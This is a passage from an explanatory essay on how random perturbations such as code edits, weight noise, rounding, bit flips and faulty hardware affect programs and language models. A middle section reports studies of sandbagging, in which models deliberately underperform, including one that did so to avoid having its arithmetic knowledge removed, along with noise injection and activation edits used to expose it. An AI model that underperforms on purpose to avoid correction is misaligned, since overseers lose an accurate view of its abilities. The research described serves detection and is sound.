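Schulte and colleagues also looked for edits that improved a program, not just ones that left it as good as before. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, using only its original tests to decide which variants to keep, and ran the bug tests on them.

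At least one variant passed a withheld test in eight of the 11 programs. By this measure, the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Only 207 of the 55,000 variants succeeded, or about one in 270, and 73 of those came from a single program. Searching up to 20,000 variants per program did not improve the results. Only 3% of the successful edits changed the line that contained the bug, and 88% were more than five lines away from it. These edits made the program avoid the fault instead of correcting it.

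This is a real gain from a single random edit. A program with a bug normally gives the same wrong answer every time, so if a variant gives the right one, the edit has changed what the program does. The variant wasn't selected just for a lucky guess, as a network that guesses its answers could be. In a narrow sense, it has gained a capability, since it handles a case that the buggy program could not.

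This is a modest addition, though, because the researchers had damaged the programs themselves, so a better version was certain to exist a few edits away. The edits also reused statements already in the program. One planted bug that no variant fixed was a call to the wrong function. Fixing it would have required finding the right call, with the right inputs, elsewhere in the code. Each bug also had only one withheld test, and a variant could pass it and still fail on similar cases, or have broken something that the original tests did not cover.

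Someone also has to find the rare good variant among thousands. *Combining Bug Detection and Test Case Generation* (2016) presents N-Prog, a tool that looks for inputs on which a neutral variant and the original program give different outputs. A developer then decides which output is right. If the original's output is right, the developer has a new test. Otherwise, the developer has found a bug.

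None of these experiments could have found many new functions. Their tests check only what a program already does or was supposed to do, so if an edit had given grep a useful new function, the tests would have recorded only whether it still searched text correctly. Nearly all the variants also differed from a working program by a single edit, and a substantial new function usually takes many lines that work together. *Argus A Guided and Traceable Mutation Testing Engine* (July 2026) presents a tool that makes chains of dependent edits, but its purpose is to expose weak tests.

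Having so many harmless edits may even make new functions harder to find. In *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, Langdon (2022) suggests that evolving programs can stagnate because of failed disruption propagation, in which a change never reaches the output and so selection cannot act on it. Langdon (2023) found that the formulas he studied were easiest to improve when they were 10 to 100 levels deep, and recommends keeping most of the code in large evolving programs within that distance of the outside world.

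## Random noise added to the weights of a trained network

The usual experiment on a neural network adds a small amount of random noise to every weight at once. The experimenter runs a benchmark on the unchanged network, adds noise of scale σ, and runs the same benchmark on the altered copy. The experimenter then goes back to the original weights and repeats the test with a larger σ. Noise of scale 0.001 typically changes a weight of 0.02 by about 5%, and noise of scale 0.01 by about half.

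### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and safety (refusing harmful requests). For each curve, they drew one random list of numbers and added larger and larger multiples of it to the trained weights, so the curve shows results along a straight line away from those weights.

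Chen and colleagues call the region in which scores stay nearly constant a basin, because a graph of the errors has a flat floor and steep walls. In Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge stayed at 76% and mathematics at 84% up to a scale of 0.0015, and safety stayed at 100% up to 0.001. Programming declined like this:

| Noise scale σ | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
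| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

The rise from 88% to 89% is too small to count as an improvement, especially from a single random direction. The curves were also nearly symmetrical, so subtracting the random numbers had about the same effect as adding them. If the direction had pointed towards better weights, adding the numbers would have helped and subtracting them would have hurt. The symmetry suggests that the slope contributed very little, as expected if a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement.

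Larger models tolerated more noise. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models by the width of their basins, meaning the range of noise that barely changes a model's scores. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and its scores declined gradually. The 7-billion-weight model had a clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's was nearly twice as wide. The width also depended on the ability being tested. Programming had a narrower basin than general knowledge in Llama and Qwen. Safety had as wide a basin as general knowledge in those two models, but a much narrower one in Mistral.

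The way a network is trained also affects how much noise its weights can tolerate. Chen and colleagues trained a small model with 127 million weights in the ordinary way, and another while adding noise to its weights at every step. With no noise added after training, the two had similar losses on ordinary text, 3.05 and 3.11. Adding noise of scale 0.035 raised the first model's loss to 7.41 and the second's to only 3.52.

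### How many directions are harmless

Each curve follows only one random direction, so Chen and colleagues also estimated how common harmless directions are. They added many different random changes to Qwen2.5-7B and counted how often its safety score stayed exactly the same. From this count, they used a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate a lower limit on the true share of harmless directions. For example, if 90,300 of 100,000 random changes leave the score intact, the true share is above 90% with 99% confidence. They report, with the same confidence, that over 90% of directions did no harm at a noise scale of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02.

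These scales do not fit the rest of their data. On their curve for the same model, the safety score is constant only up to 0.001, and the programming score is zero by 0.006. They also give the noise scale for one safety calculation as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, so the scales in this test may be ten times too large. The conclusion that most small random changes are harmless doesn't depend on the exact scale, but the figure of 0.01 needs confirmation.

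The test also covers only random directions. In the optimised directions, even the shortest change ruined the scores. Chen and colleagues found these directions by repeatedly moving the weights to increase the error and rescaling the total change after each step.

Random noise of scale 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B a distance of about 251, measured over all its weights together. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with good answers, moved it only 3.14. So a change about 80 times smaller can teach a model to answer in a particular way, provided that training determines its direction.

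### Why likelihood falls smoothly

Chen and colleagues found no basin when they measured likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. The curve of likelihood against noise bends gradually from the start, much as the formula for expected damage predicts.

Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 80% and its closest rival 10%, and the software always picks the most likely word. If noise changes these probabilities to 55% and 30%, the right word has become much less likely, but the software still picks it. The answer, and therefore the benchmark score, can change only when the rival becomes more likely than the right word. Once noise is strong enough to change many words, long answers such as programs fail almost all at once.

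Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold is only part of the explanation. They asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help hacking a government database and had the software pick the most likely word each time, so that any difference between the answers came from the weights. The copies worded their answers differently but all refused, so the noise had changed which words were most likely without changing the kind of answer. This observation is useful, but a refusal can vary more in its wording than a correct program can.

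Likelihood is a more sensitive measure of damage than benchmark scores. A developer who checks only the scores could conclude that the noise did no harm when the model is already much closer to failure.

### Rounding weights and deleting layers

Developers routinely alter trained models to make them cheaper to run. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). A 16-bit weight can have up to 65,536 different values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight 16.

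To compare rounding with random noise, suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08, and the permitted values are evenly spaced across this range. Rounding a weight to the nearest permitted value changes it by at most half the gap between values. If the errors are spread evenly within that limit, their standard deviation is the gap divided by √12. The last column of the table gives the programming score of Qwen2.5-7B under random noise of about the same scale.

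| Bits per weight | Gap between values | Equivalent noise scale | Score under similar noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | about 88% |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.0031 | about 80% |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0066 | 0% |

By this estimate, rounding to 8 bits does almost no damage, rounding to 4 bits does some, and rounding to 3 bits ruins the model. These results are calculated rather than measured on rounded models. Practical methods often do less damage because they use a separate range for each small group of weights and choose the rounding to change the network's outputs as little as possible. Rounding cannot add knowledge to a network because it only discards digits.

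Even deleting a whole layer may disrupt a language model less than expected, because in most of these models each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing the numbers it receives. Without one layer, the total lacks one contribution, but the next layer still receives numbers broadly like those it received in training. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on removing layers and individual weights as further evidence that large models tolerate such changes.

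Deleting one layer can move a network's weights as far as adding small random noise to all of them. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with roughly 250 million weights. If a typical weight is 0.02, deleting a layer, which is equivalent to setting its weights to zero, moves the network a distance of about 316. Noise of scale 0.0038 across the whole network moves it equally far. But this distance doesn't reliably predict the damage, because deletion changes only one layer, and some layers matter much more than others.

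### Noise that raises scores

Some models do score much higher with noise in their weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested models that were underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They produced this behaviour in three ways. Some models were instructed to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a certain password. In the third method, the prompt asked Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, for its best performance, but included a note from its developers saying they would withhold the model and remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5% in arithmetic.

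For each test, Tice and colleagues made five independent draws of noise and raised its scale from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They divided the best score from these runs by the score without noise. A ratio of 1 means noise never helped, and 2 means the best noisy copy doubled the original score. They did the same for ordinary versions of the models, which had a normal prompt, the password, or a note that penalised low scores instead of high ones.

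| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, ordinary version | Ratio, underperforming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
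| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Developers' note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all the models and tests in the study, the ordinary versions had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and the underperforming ones between 1.18 and 10.29. A simple classifier using only these ratios told the two kinds apart with about 96% accuracy, including on models left out of its training.

The small gains of the ordinary models are weak evidence that noise improved them. The range of scales includes zero noise, so the ratio cannot fall below 1 even if every noisy copy is worse. Each test also takes the best of about 500 runs without checking it on held-out questions, so a rise from 60 right answers to 64 (a ratio of 1.07) may be luck.

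The largest ratios can also mislead when the original model scores below chance. A model told to answer wrongly might get only 5 of 100 four-choice questions right. If noise destroyed its ability to follow that instruction and left it choosing at random, it would get about 25 right. The ratio would be 5, even though the noise had added no capability.

The mathematics problems are better evidence because the model has to produce a number, and a random number is almost never right. In two noisy runs, Mistral Large went from about 20 correct answers out of 30 to all 30. Without noise, its written reasoning for the wrong answers had discussed the threshold in the developers' note. In the two perfect runs, its reasoning did not mention these incentives. The gain is large and convincing, although 30 questions is a small test and the original behaviour was fragile. When Tice and colleagues removed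 a phrase about monitoring from the prompt, the model returned to full performance without noise.

Noise also worked on a model whose weights were already rounded. Tice and colleagues describe their Llama model with 70 billion weights as an 8-bit version, though the version they cite is 4-bit. When instructed to underperform, this model had ratios between 1.56 and 2.74. Rounding alone evidently had not stopped it from following the instruction.

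### Why suppression can fail before skill

An underperforming model's wrong answers depend on both a skill that favours the right answer and a suppressing mechanism that responds to something in the prompt by shifting the model away from that answer. Random noise damages both, but not necessarily at the same rate.

Suppose the skill adds 5 points to the right answer and the suppression subtracts 6. The total is −1, so the model answers wrongly. If noise weakens the suppression by a third, to 4 points, and the skill by a tenth, to 4.5, the total becomes +0.5 and the model answers correctly, even though both parts work less well. With more noise, the skill fails too and the score falls again. If the noise had weakened both parts by a fifth, the total would have been −0.8 and the answer would still have been wrong.

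Tice and colleagues accept that their method depends on this difference. They warn that it may work less well on harder tasks, such as software engineering, where the skill itself may be fragile. Chen and colleagues' basin measurements also give some reason for caution, because programming tolerated less noise than general knowledge in two of their models. Noise strong enough to remove a suppressing mechanism might therefore destroy programming skill first.

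These gains come from capabilities the models already had, so the noise only had to damage whatever was suppressing the right answers. Without any noise, a password-locked model solves the problems when the prompt contains the password, the models instructed to answer wrongly do well with a normal prompt, and Mistral Large does well with a different developers' note.

This still contradicts the simplest version of the claim that outside changes only break a system. The noise raised the score by breaking something that had been lowering it.

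### Later tests of the method

The most direct retest gave much weaker results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to identify which ones did. The researchers tried noise only after the contest, when they already knew which models were underperforming.

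The best score with noise averaged 1.094 times the original score on tasks where the models were underperforming, and 1.038 times on tasks where they were not. For a model that starts at 50%, that means best scores of about 55% and 52%. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied too much for the ratio to reliably identify an underperforming model. In the clearest cases, noise raised the score of a model called Cedar by a quarter, but Cedar often improved with noise even when the password had already unlocked it.

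Taylor and colleagues had seen ratios of about 2 in models told directly to underperform, so their results partly agree with the earlier ones. Their password-locked models were probably harder cases. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, including the probabilities it gave to different words. A model trained this way may have no simple rule for answering wrongly that noise could disrupt, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

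Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored performance in both underperforming models, so the failure of noise did not mean that the skills were missing. One of the models, Oak, improved by about 35 percentage points on a set of computer security exercises, compared with 13 from the password.

In an experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers added noise to models that had learned to keep a piece of information secret. They left the weights alone and added the noise to one layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes from a particular input. Seeing the resulting answers did not make an auditor significantly better at discovering the secret.

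An intervention more precise than random noise helps explain why suppression is easy to remove from some models and hard to remove from others. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's activations when it was underperforming with those when it was answering normally. They then reset the activations along one direction at one layer to their normal value. This restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs with models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The median recovery was 96% of the lost performance.

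The same correction failed at every layer of a fourth kind of model, whose training had spread the suppression across many layers. Tan and colleagues could still restore its skill by inserting the stored activations that the password would have produced. The skill had survived in both kinds of model, but a change at one point could restore it only in the earlier kind.

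## Bit flips and faulty hardware

A bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Radiation, low voltage and ageing components can cause bit flips. A hardware fault usually alters only a few stored numbers, but it can change one of them enormously, whereas random noise on every weight changes each one slightly.

### How a computer stores a weight

Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16. The first bit holds the sign, the next eight the exponent and the last seven the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the size of the weight is

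(1 + fraction/128) × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup>

The closest value to 0.01 in this format has an exponent of 120 and a fraction of 36, which gives (1 + 36/128) × 2<sup>−7</sup>, or 0.01001. The effect of flipping a single bit of this weight depends greatly on the bit's position.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.01392 |
| Sign | −0.01001 |
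| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02002 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.16016 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10<sup>36</sup> |

The flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.6%. The flip in the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>. Nearly all weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, and numbers smaller than 1 always have a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping it makes them much larger. Some other exponent flips shrink the weight almost to zero, which usually matters less because a typical weight of 0.01 already contributes little.

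Other formats limit the damage. Float16 also has 16 bits, but only five of them hold the exponent, so the worst flip turns 0.01 into about 655. An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale that many weights share. The worst flip moves a weight by 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight sharing that scale.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that language models recovered best from a bit flip with integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field. Float32 has an exponent field of the same size, but it has 32 bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the exponent.

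### Random flips in a running model

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 sets of questions covering reasoning, several languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in a number the model had just computed. Averaged over the three models, accuracy never fell by more than about 5 percentage points.

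The models did much worse when every flip hit the highest exponent bit. One model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84% to 63%. For flips at other positions, Huang and colleagues report accuracies between 80.46% and 92.89%. The upper figure would be a gain of almost nine points from random flips. It is probably a misprint, since they do not remark on it and none of their other results shows a gain close to that size.

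Only two of the 234 average scores for runs with faults in Huang and colleagues' main results are higher than the score without faults, by 0.02 and 0.05 points. They attribute fluctuations of this size to the way their software extracts answers from the text. But each average covers many different flips, so a few helpful ones could be hidden among the harmful ones.

A model can often tolerate an error because later layers dilute it. In one test, a fault in any of the first 29 layers left accuracy at 81% to 82%, while a fault in the last three reduced it to about 80%. A damaged weight does more harm than an error in a computed number because it affects every word that follows, whereas the computing error can disappear if it doesn't change the next word. When faults struck while models were reading a programming problem, computing errors lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and damaged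 weights lowered it to 38.2%.

Some faults made a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese. The faults only brought out a latent capability, since English and Chinese were the two main languages in the model's training data, but a user who had only seen it write English might think it had learned a new language.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into individual instructions on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. Such a fault can crash the program by corrupting the address where the chip looks for data. In six models with up to 3.2 billion weights, one fault changed the output or crashed the program in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. The expected figure for eight independent faults is 85.9%, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently,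 rarely cancelling each other out.

Flips in the low-order bits silently changed the output in at most about 1% of runs, compared with up to 24% for the highest exponent bit. In one example, a single flip turned a number of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10<sup>37</sup>, and the error spread through later calculations.

This experiment could hardly have found an improvement. Chai and colleagues counted any change in the output as corruption, and for the tests with right answers, they used only questions the model already answered correctly.

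Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped between one in 10<sup>12</sup> and one in 10,000 of the bits in models' weights and looked at how the answers went wrong. At low rates, the faulty answers were mostly fluent text with bad reasoning. On competition mathematics, higher rates also produced answers that mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually strings of meaningless symbols. Programming models failed more abruptly, and above about one flip per billion bits, all their faulty answers were meaningless symbols.

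A model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format has 112 billion bits. At one flip per billion bits, about 112 bits flip, and about seven of those flips hit a weight's highest exponent bit. At one flip per 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about nine in ten copies of the model have no flips at all, so some of the bad reasoning at the lowest rates may be the model's ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues give one flip per 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> bits as typical of protected memory in data centres, and one per 100,000 to a million bits for equipment exposed to radiation.

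A model stored as 8-bit integers can survive far more flips, but not reliably. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped bits at a rate of three per 10,000 in OPT-125M, a small language model with about 125 million weights. They flipped only the weights of its main layers, which hold about 680 million bits, so each trial involved roughly 200,000 flips.

Most of Liu and Chen's 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) were catastrophic, which they defined as a perplexity above 100. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts text, and at 100 the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely continuations. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442.

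The researchers examined some of the catastrophic trials and found individual flips that could cause a collapse on their own. A network can therefore tolerate nearly all of about 200,000 changes and still fail because of one.

### Chosen flips and the super weight

The results for OPT-125M give a rough idea of how rare such critical bits are. If each catastrophic trial came from a single critical bit, the 5.2% failure rate implies about 180 critical bits among the 680 million. A random flip would then have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one, while an attacker who knows which bit to change needs only one flip.

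In a large language model, one deliberately chosen bit flip can push accuracy on multiple-choice questions below chance. This can happen if the model names none of the options or keeps choosing wrong ones. Liu and Chen also cite earlier research in which three chosen flips ruined an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

Some language models also have a "super weight", a single parameter whose removal ruins their ability to generate text. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, so this damage doesn't depend on creating an enormous number. Zeroing the super weight also moves the network a much shorter distance in weight space than random noise that does no visible harm.

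These examples support the claim that a working system can depend on a few irreplaceable parts. The same models survive many random changes elsewhere, so the examples don't show that most parts are irreplaceable.

The danger also depends on how the weights are stored. Liu and Chen rewrote the weights of several models to spread the influence of each one over many others. The rewritten networks perform the same calculation as the originals, apart from rounding. None of them collapsed in 1,000 random trials, and reproducing a particular one-bit failure took thousands of flips. The same knowledge can therefore be much safer in another form, so a one-bit failure doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge itself is fragile.

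A deliberately chosen bit flip can do more than damage. Liu and Chen mention an attack that installs a hidden behaviour with one flip, though this is a targeted edit rather than a random change.

### Faulty machines in data centres

Much computer memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes can miss three or more flips in the same piece of data. The codes also don't protect against a processor that calculates wrongly. Engineers call a wrong result that triggers no error signal silent data corruption.

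Engineers at Google and Meta published accounts of such processors in 2021. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both accounts as evidence that some defects in individual devices cause errors only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads. A chip can therefore pass its factory tests and still make mistakes later.

The problem became more important as companies began to train models on thousands of chips at once. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is about one interruption per 390 years of GPU time. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

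Ma and colleagues studied the effects of real faults. They compared 15 machines that had given wrong results in a cloud provider's routine tests with 15 healthy ones. They fixed the order of every calculation so that all the healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers. Any difference on a faulty machine therefore came from its hardware.

In an experiment that checked the calculations layer by layer, three of the faulty machines made no errors. On the worst, machine 11, nearly 3% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of hundreds. Even so, the errors had little effect on the gradient, which the training software uses to update the weights. At worst, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

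Ma and colleagues then trained a new model with about 8 billion weights on each faulty machine, without correcting any errors. The loss stayed nearly identical to the loss on a healthy machine, but the weights gradually drifted away from the healthy model's weights. On machine 13, the weights were identical to the healthy model's for about 450 steps before they began to drift. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most of the faulty machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. The errors therefore seem mainly to have started the drift by slightly changing the course of training, and later training steps then increased the difference.

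A different path can lead to a higher score. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on several sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares some of the results.

| Fine-tuning | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| Healthy machine | 90.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Healthy machine, examples in another order | 89.5% | 38.8% | 86.3% |
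| Faulty machine 11 | 90.6% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Faulty machine 8 | 89.8% | 38.2% | 85.2% |
| Faulty machine 6 | 0.0% | 36.9% | 84.7% |

Machine 11, which had the highest error rates in the earlier experiments, produced the best score on OpenBookQA, 3.3 points above the healthy machine's. Its advantage was most likely luck. Just reordering the training examples raised the healthy machine's score by 2.5 points, and Machine 11 did slightly worse than the healthy machine on the other two sets. Most of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning, which was also done on the healthy machine.

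Machine 6's result on CosmosQA was much worse than an unlucky order of examples would cause. The model's loss rose sharply near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model answered no questions correctly. Machines 4 and 7 had similar spikes earlier, but their models recovered as training continued. A fault during training can therefore be less harmful than the same fault in a finished model, because later training may repair the damage.

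### Faults that fade and faults that last

Altenbernd and colleagues studied this recovery in small models similar to Llama. During training, they flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, which combine a layer's inputs with its weights, and then restored the original bits. Only flips in exponent bits measurably raised the final loss.

The effect of a fault depended on the stage of the training step. Faults in the forward pass, when the network processes an example and produces an output, sometimes caused a spike in the loss that disappeared almost at once. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how to change each weight, so an error can alter the weights themselves. Faults there did much more lasting damage.

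The frequency of the faults also mattered. The next table gives the loss of a model with 60 million weights after 1,000 training steps, with faults in one calculation of the backward pass.

| Frequency of faults | Average final loss |
|---|---|
| No faults | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

When faults were rare, training had time to recover between them. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, faults that struck about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps raised the final loss of this model from 3.50 to 3.61, and that of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 3.26 to 3.34. Across the models Altenbernd and colleagues tested, this was like losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training. When they had the software repeat any step with a suspicious weight update, the final loss returned to normal.

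Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks a gradient that is too long before the software uses it to change the weights, prevented some of the worst damage. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient could stop the affected weights from changing for the rest of the run. But if a fault made the gradient infinitely long, clipping reduced the whole gradient to zero, and the model learned nothing from that batch of examples.

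Faults that did not raise the loss still changed the weights, as they had on the real faulty machines. Errors can therefore occur during training even when the loss looks normal.

Real defects can be more complicated than single flips. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 error patterns. One defect corrupted small square patches in a grid of results, and another corrupted a whole row. They used such patterns to inject faults into 7,664 training runs. Training withstood infrequent faults, but moderately frequent ones could make it fail completely if they hit critical parts of the chip or if the model used certain number formats.

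### Real and simulated faults compared

Injecting faults lets a researcher repeat the same training run with and without a fault, and vary the fault's position, timing and frequency. But the researcher has to assume what real faults look like. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately used much higher fault rates than large data centres have reported, so their results show how damage grows with the fault rate but not how much damage to expect in practice.

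Altenbernd and colleagues simulated errors in matrix multiplications, which may also be unrepresentative of real faults. Ma and colleagues checked these calculations on the real faulty machines with a standard checksum method and found frequent errors on only one machine. Altenbernd and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the real faults were in other parts of the chips. If so, their experiments simulated a kind of fault that was uncommon among those machines. Many of the errors may instead have been too small for the checksum to detect.

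Experiments on real faulty machines don't need these assumptions, but they are difficult to do. Ma and colleagues had only 15 faulty machines, and their measurements affected the faults. Comparing the numbers after every layer kept the processors less busy, which probably made errors less frequent. One machine made errors in every step during the gradient experiment, but only rarely when the researchers checked every layer.

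Incident reports from data centres are biased towards harmful faults, because operators usually notice a fault when it interrupts training or produces an obvious error. They would rarely record a fault that left a model as good as before, and would be even less likely to investigate a model that turned out slightly better than expected. Meta's six interruptions therefore don't show what share of all faults are harmful.

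The machines that Ma and colleagues studied are a fairer sample, because the cloud provider identified them by comparing their results with known correct values. A machine could fail this test even if its fault would not harm a model. Most of the models fine-tuned on these machines performed about as well as those fine-tuned on a healthy machine, and the clearest improvement was only slightly larger than the effect of reordering the training examples.

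None of these researchers tried to find bit flips that help. Doing so would require selecting the most helpful of many flips and testing them again on held-out questions.

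## Random edits to code followed by selection

When Schulte and colleagues looked for edits that happened to repair a bug, they rarely went more than one edit from a working program. A search can go much further if it keeps the edited versions that score well and edits them again. A well-known attempt to teach a computer this way dates from 1958. In 1966, Eden told the Wistar symposium that every such attempt had failed.

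### Friedberg's learning machine

R. M. Friedberg wanted computers to perform tasks for which nobody could give them a precise method. According to The Harvard Crimson, he ran his tests in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704 in Poughkeepsie. The 704 simulated a simple computer he had designed, called Herman, along with a "teacher" that judged Herman's results and a "learner" that changed Herman's program. The learner tried many programs and, at each position, favoured the instruction that had most often been there when the program succeeded.

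In 1958 Friedberg reported limited success with this method. His machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks he could imagine, and it could not learn harder tasks. Suppose a random program has a 1 in 300,000 chance of doing one simple task. If a job consists of two such tasks, and a program gets no credit for doing only one, the chance falls to 1 in 90 billion. Finding a program that does both could have taken a million hours on the computers of the time.

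The method also credited instructions individually, although an instruction is usually useful only in combination with others. For example, a program might have two positions, the first holding A or C and the second B or D. If AB and CD work but AD and CB fail, each instruction appears in one working program and one failing program. The learner's records then give no basis for preferring any of the four instructions, even though half of all the programs work.

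### Evolving a logic function in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, gave partial credit and got a very different result. They used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, occasionally with errors, and compete for computing time. A program that runs faster makes more copies, and each new copy replaces a neighbour or its own parent. Selection happens without anyone choosing the winners, though the researchers decided what would make a program run faster.

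Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Errors could replace, insert or delete an instruction, and about four in five copies of the original program were exact.

The researchers were most interested in a function called EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the shorter strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. Avida's only logical instruction is nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus instructions to fetch, move and output the numbers. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

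The experiment rewarded programs for performing any of nine functions. Performing either of the two easiest doubled a program's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Other populations went without some of these rewards.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
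| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned a reward. A program that had assembled half of EQU gained no advantage from it, so selection did not preserve that progress. EQU still evolved in at least one population whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was essential.

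In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th change in the line of descent that eventually outcompeted the others. Of those 111 changes, 45 made the program fitter, 48 did not affect its fitness and 18 made it less fit. In the first program to perform EQU, removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the function. The program also used 22 of those instructions for simpler functions.

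The mutation just before the one that produced EQU was among the most harmful. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest rewarded functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. To test whether EQU depended on this mutation or had merely followed it by chance, the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer do so. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five of the mutations immediately before EQU were harmful, and three of those five were necessary for it.

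These three mutations were harmful when they occurred, and a test of single changes would have counted them as plain damage. Whether a change helps can depend on another change that has not happened yet, so counts of harmful edits, such as those for C and Java programs, may be a poor guide to what a longer search can do.

EQU is also an added capability rather than a latent one, because the original program could perform no logic functions and no single mutation could have given it even the easiest. Random mutations and selection produced EQU in fewer than half of the populations, but those successes mean that Eden's report of universal failure no longer holds.

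The researchers rewarded a series of simpler functions, and one could object that this convenient choice made success likely. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such a series, because it holds that complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer in biology, but the requirement is a serious limitation for an engineer, because somebody has to find a series of easier tasks that leads to the one that matters, and for many tasks nobody knows one.

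### Why Avida's language tolerates mutation

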